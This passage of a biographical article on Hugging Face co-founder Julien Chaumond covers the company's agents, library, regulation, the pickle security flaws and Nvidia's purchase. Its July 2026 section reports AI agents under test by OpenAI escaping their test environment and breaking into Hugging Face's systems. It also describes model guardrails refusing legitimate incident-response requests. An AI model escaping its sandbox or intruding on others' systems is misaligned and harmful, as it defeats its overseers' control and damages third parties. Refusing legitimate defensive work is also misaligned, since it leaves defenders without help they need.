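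A longer task repeats the loop more times. The standard setup had two sets of tools, one for files on the desktop and one for controlling a web browser, and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The figure of 50 lines somewhat understates what the agent needs, since it leaves out the code that connects to the tools, and the language model makes all the decisions. But many developers were using large frameworks to build agents at the time, and Chaumond showed that the central part could be very short.

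Others soon built on the idea. *TinyAgents* (2025), a follow-up article from May, tried a version in which the model writes a small program instead of asking for tools one at a time. A week later the company released a Python version of about 70 lines (Hugging Face, *Tiny Agents in Python*, 2025). Users can now set up an agent without programming the loop, by writing a short file that names the model, the provider and the tools (Hugging Face, *Agent Libraries*).

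From the summer of 2025, most of the work Exceeds AI lists for him is smaller. He rewrote documentation, made the names of the paid plans consistent and fixed broken links. In March 2026 he renamed the company's package in Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. The list is unusual for the CTO of a company almost ten years old. It is also incomplete, because one would expect much of his work to be in the Hub's server code, which isn't public.

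### The library and the Hub in 2026

Transformers now supports more than 750 types of model, according to *Transformers Model Integration Contracts* (Ziadé, 2026). A year earlier, the library already had a million lines of Python, according to Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025). Its maintainers have since cut it back by dropping TensorFlow. Wolf and colleagues had promoted the library's support for both PyTorch and TensorFlow, but *Write Once, Run Everywhere with PyTorch Transformers* (Cuenca, 2026) reports that over 90% of use was already on PyTorch and that the change removed 231,000 lines.

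A library of this size is hard to test. Hugging Face has more than 88,000 tests that run on ordinary processors and runs over 200,000 more on GPUs every day. Ziadé describes a serious error that still got through in July 2026. A change to one model's attention code accidentally gave a related model, UMT5, access during training to the word it was supposed to predict. Nothing crashed, and the error remained for almost two months. The team has since built tests around very small models, which take little enough compute to run often, and one of these tests catches the error.

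The Hub has grown even faster. It had 2,097 models in 2020. By September 2026 it had more than 3 million, along with 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and over 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which had just agreed to buy the company, so the figures come from an interested party. The model count is also a poor measure of how many models are in use, since anyone can upload one and many are fine-tuned copies of others.

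Chaumond has described his part in this modestly. In the Hugging Face question-and-answer session, he said he spent a lot of his time on the Hub, but "I wouldn't say anything was super hard technically". He thought a few big decisions about how to build it mattered more. He often credits the infrastructure and datasets teams in comments on the site. The company also consults users on engineering plans that others might keep internal. It copied the Gitaly announcement from a staff Slack message and posted it on the forum to get feedback.

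## Public positions on open AI and the sale to Nvidia

### Who speaks for open models

Chaumond has said much more publicly about file storage than about policy. His Hugging Face profile gives his interests as "ML/AI for everyone, building products to propel communities fwd", and he traces the company's move towards open work to developers' enthusiasm for its version of BERT. These are reasons for sharing models in general, and they don't address the argument that some models may be too dangerous to share. Almost all the positions on record about AI risk and regulation come from Delangue or from the company as a whole.

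In late 2024 Chaumond announced that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the Alibaba model he later used for Tiny Agents, was the default in HuggingChat, the company's chatbot. Around the same time, Delangue said on a podcast that he was a little worried about how many of the best open models came from China, because he didn't want one or two countries to be much stronger in AI than the rest. The choice of Qwen is weak evidence that Chaumond disagreed, since he may have shared the worry and still thought Qwen was the best open model available.

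Delangue does most of Hugging Face's political work. He spoke at a House committee hearing in June 2023 and at a Senate forum on AI that September, according to the list of policy submissions on the company's site. He argued in his House testimony that open models make safety research possible. One of his examples was watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's text so that software can later recognise the text as machine-written. Researchers at the University of Maryland had studied the technique on OPT, a model Meta had released. Watermarking changes how a model picks each word, so it is hard for outsiders to study on a model they can't run.

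Delangue also cited a Stanford study of how well AI developers met the requirements of the EU's AI Act, then a draft. Several developers, including Anthropic, scored below 25%, while BigScience, a research project that Hugging Face had hosted, did far better. This argument is weaker than the one about watermarking, because much of the score was for disclosure, and a project that publishes its data and methods will do well on that whether or not its model is safe.

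The company also joined a coalition that lobbied over the AI Act, along with GitHub, Creative Commons and three other organisations. According to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, they objected that the law might treat an open-source project as a commercial product merely because other people build on it. A volunteer who published a small language model could then face duties meant for a company that sells software for screening job applicants. But exempting the volunteer also has a drawback, because the company selling the software may not know what the model was trained on, and the volunteer may be the only person who does.

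Perhaps the hardest objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back. If OpenAI finds people misusing one of its closed models, it can change the model or cut off their access. A developer who finds the same problem in an open-weight model can delete it from the Hub, but everyone who has already downloaded the weights still has them and can remove the safeguards with further training. Delangue has compared restrictions on AI to tying everybody's hands so that nobody can throw a punch. He is right that restrictions also burden people who meant no harm, but that doesn't resolve the problem of mistakes that can't be undone. This problem matters much more for a model that can break into computer networks than for Chaumond's EsperBERTo, which nobody will ever need to recall.

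### The French data protection regulator

Chaumond's profile lists two articles about outside scrutiny of Hugging Face. Both give the company's position, and he may have written them with colleagues, so they are better evidence of company policy than of his personal opinions.

The first, from May 2023, announced that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, had picked Hugging Face for a support programme. More than 40 companies had applied for three places. The CNIL's *Enhanced support* names the other two successful companies as Contentsquare, which analyses how people use websites, and Lifen, which handles medical data. The regulator's criteria included a company's growth, its commitment to the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the effect of its work on individuals. It chose Hugging Face because the platform's community was central to the new legal questions that AI raised.

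For several months, CNIL's lawyers and engineers would answer the company's questions, train its staff, review how it handled personal data and make recommendations. This support didn't certify the company as compliant, and the company didn't claim that it did. Hugging Face (2023) called its data protection duties "daunting and necessary" and pointed to work it had already done. BigScience had considered privacy when choosing its training data and deciding how to share its model. BigCode, a project with the software company ServiceNow, had built tools for pseudonymisation, which replaces details such as names with stand-ins.

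The recall problem applies to personal data too. The GDPR often gives people the right to have their data deleted. If someone finds their home address in a dataset on the Hub and asks for its removal, the dataset's publisher can delete it from the Hub's copy. But other users may have already downloaded the dataset, and some may have used it to train models that can reproduce the address. Others may have fine-tuned those models and published the results under new names.

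Two years after the support programme began, Berkouk and Charles (2025), researchers at the CNIL's laboratory, took up this question in *Open source AI project*. They credit the free exchange of models and datasets with some of AI's greatest successes, but warn that it makes personal data hard to trace. Their project deals with the "genealogy" of models and datasets on the Hub, meaning which ones descend from which. A good genealogy would help the person in the example find the models that might contain their address, although it couldn't delete anything from other people's computers.

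In November 2023 an article introducing storage regions, which let organisations choose where the Hub keeps their files, appeared on Chaumond's profile. The article is typical of his public response to regulation, which he has treated as an engineering problem.

### Wiz and the pickle problem

The second article, from April 2024, concerned two critical security risks that researchers at the cloud security company Wiz had found in the Hub. According to CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*, attackers could have used these to reach millions of private models. The article on Chaumond's profile announced that Hugging Face had fixed the flaws and was now a Wiz customer.

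Much of the trouble came from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving a program's data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and these instructions can call Python functions. An attacker can therefore publish a model file that runs other code as soon as someone loads it. This is dangerous on a user's laptop, and more so on Hugging Face's servers, which run models for many customers at once.

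Hugging Face already had a safer format, Safetensors, which its engineer Nicolas Patry had developed. A Safetensors file lists the model's tables of weights, with their sizes and positions, and then gives the weights themselves. The loading program only copies the weights into memory and runs no instructions from the file. The security firm Trail of Bits had audited the format.

Hugging Face considered banning pickle files or doing nothing, but chose a middle course "for now". It would keep accepting the files but scan them, put warnings on suspicious ones, steer users towards Safetensors and isolate the servers where models run. The company reasoned that researchers were used to pickle and that many of their uses carried little risk. It also complained that large technology and security firms had done little to help.

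This position is in some tension with the same article's advice not to use pickle in production. Scanners miss things, and a warning protects only the people who read it. But an immediate ban would have blocked many older models whose authors might never have converted them. The company also left open the possibility of ending pickle support later, which gave developers a reason to switch.

This is probably the fullest argument about a security risk in anything that lists Chaumond as an author, and it is for reducing the risk rather than banning its source. That approach is easier to defend for file formats than for dangerous models. Hugging Face can rescan a pickle file daily while it is on the Hub, and a user can convert it without losing any of the model's capabilities. If the model itself is dangerous, changing the format doesn't help. Chaumond stayed involved with the subject. In April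 2026 he announced a transfer of Safetensors on social media, according to gentic.news, whose one-line entry doesn't name the recipient.

### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the authorities and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI later contacted the company and acknowledged responsibility. Delangue described the intrusion as the first publicly reported attack by an autonomous AI agent.

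Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI models in their response to the attack, but the guardrails on American models got in the way, according to *Hugging Face CEO Warns Banning Open-Source AI Harms Cybersecurity Defenders*, an anonymous summary of Delangue's remarks. Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse certain requests. They can easily block legitimate requests, because someone investigating an attack has to ask about the same code and techniques as someone planning one. The company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, so no outside provider could refuse a request and details of the attack didn't have to leave the company.

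Delangue concluded that restricting open models would hurt defenders most. The incident partly supports this, because a security team in the middle of an attack can't wait for a provider to decide whether its questions are legitimate. However, an attacker could have downloaded GLM 5.2 just as easily. The case is also as much about badly aimed guardrails as about open weights, and a closed provider could fix that problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version of its model.

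People worried about AI risk were more interested in the agents. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its writer had followed the arguments for years without really believing that humans could lose control of AI in the near future, and changed their mind after the intrusion. In September, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, brought the debate about human extinction to millions of people who, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), hadn't known that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of it. Fortune (2026) suggested that the post spread so far partly because the Hugging Face incident had given people a tangible example of AI going rogue.

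Neither reaction settles the argument about open weights. The agents came from OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, so a ban on open-weight models would not have stopped them. But the intrusion showed how much damage capable agents might do, which makes it more worrying that nobody can recall weights after release. Delangue gave Hugging Face's public account of the incident, which includes no statement by Chaumond.

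### From refusing Nvidia's money to selling the company

Hugging Face had taken money from many investors since its $15 million round in 2019. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the total at $395 million, including $235 million in 2023 at a valuation of $4.5 billion, which leaves about $140 million for 2021 and 2022. In *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI*, an employee told the Reuters Institute that a wide range of investors mattered to all three founders, including Chaumond, because it kept any single investor from controlling the company. This account is second-hand, but it is one of the few statements about ownership that mention him by name.

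The company acted on that principle in late 2025, when it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion. The figures are from the Financial Times, as cited by Artificial Studio (2026), a software vendor's blog. Delangue was still arguing for competition over consolidation on 20 July 2026, in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

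About six weeks later, on 3 September, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion would go into an equity programme to keep employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The price was about 86 times the company's annualised revenue of $150 million, and nearly twice what Nvidia had paid for Mellanox, its largest acquisition until then. The shareholders' part was 1.7 times the valuation Hugging Face had refused less than a year earlier.

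In his announcement, Huang wrote that Delangue had approached him. Hugging Face also had other bidders. Huang praised what "Clem, Julien, Thomas and the team" have built, and all three founders plan to join Nvidia with the rest of the staff. Chaumond's view of the sale and his part in the decision are much less clear, since the public explanations came from Huang and Delangue.

Nvidia has a good commercial reason to want open models to succeed. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic are all developing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia's. People who download a model from the Hub usually run it on Nvidia's GPUs, as Fortune (2026) pointed out a week before the announcement. Nvidia is therefore likely to sell more GPUs as more companies choose open models over closed ones.

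This makes Huang's promise to keep the Hub open to models from every developer easier to believe than his promise to keep it neutral between chips and cloud services, with no need for Nvidia hardware. The first promise suits Nvidia, while the second conflicts with its interests. HotHardware's *It's Official* reports that a main worry, from the first rumours of the deal, was that Nvidia would favour its own chips and CUDA, the software that developers use to program them. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) likewise describes the purchase as part of an effort to increase Nvidia's control over the software that AI developers depend on.

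Nvidia could keep the literal terms of Huang's promise and still gain an advantage. For example, someone has to decide the order in which outside companies are listed in Inference Providers, the service Chaumond worked on in 2025. Nvidia could put providers that use its chips at the top without blocking any others. It could also have engineers make new models run fast on Nvidia GPUs before working on rival chips. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of models and data to the Hub, with more than 500 models, so it would own the platform on which its models compete for attention.

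The US Justice Department is asking similar questions. On 28 October, Reuters reported that officials were examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of one of the main routes by which AI models reach developers, and whether Nvidia could then use the platform against its competitors. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, adds that the department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct for years, including how it sells chips, and that France has its own antitrust investigation. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, but CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The inquiry may not lead to a lawsuit to block the deal, and as of 4 December 2026 Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.
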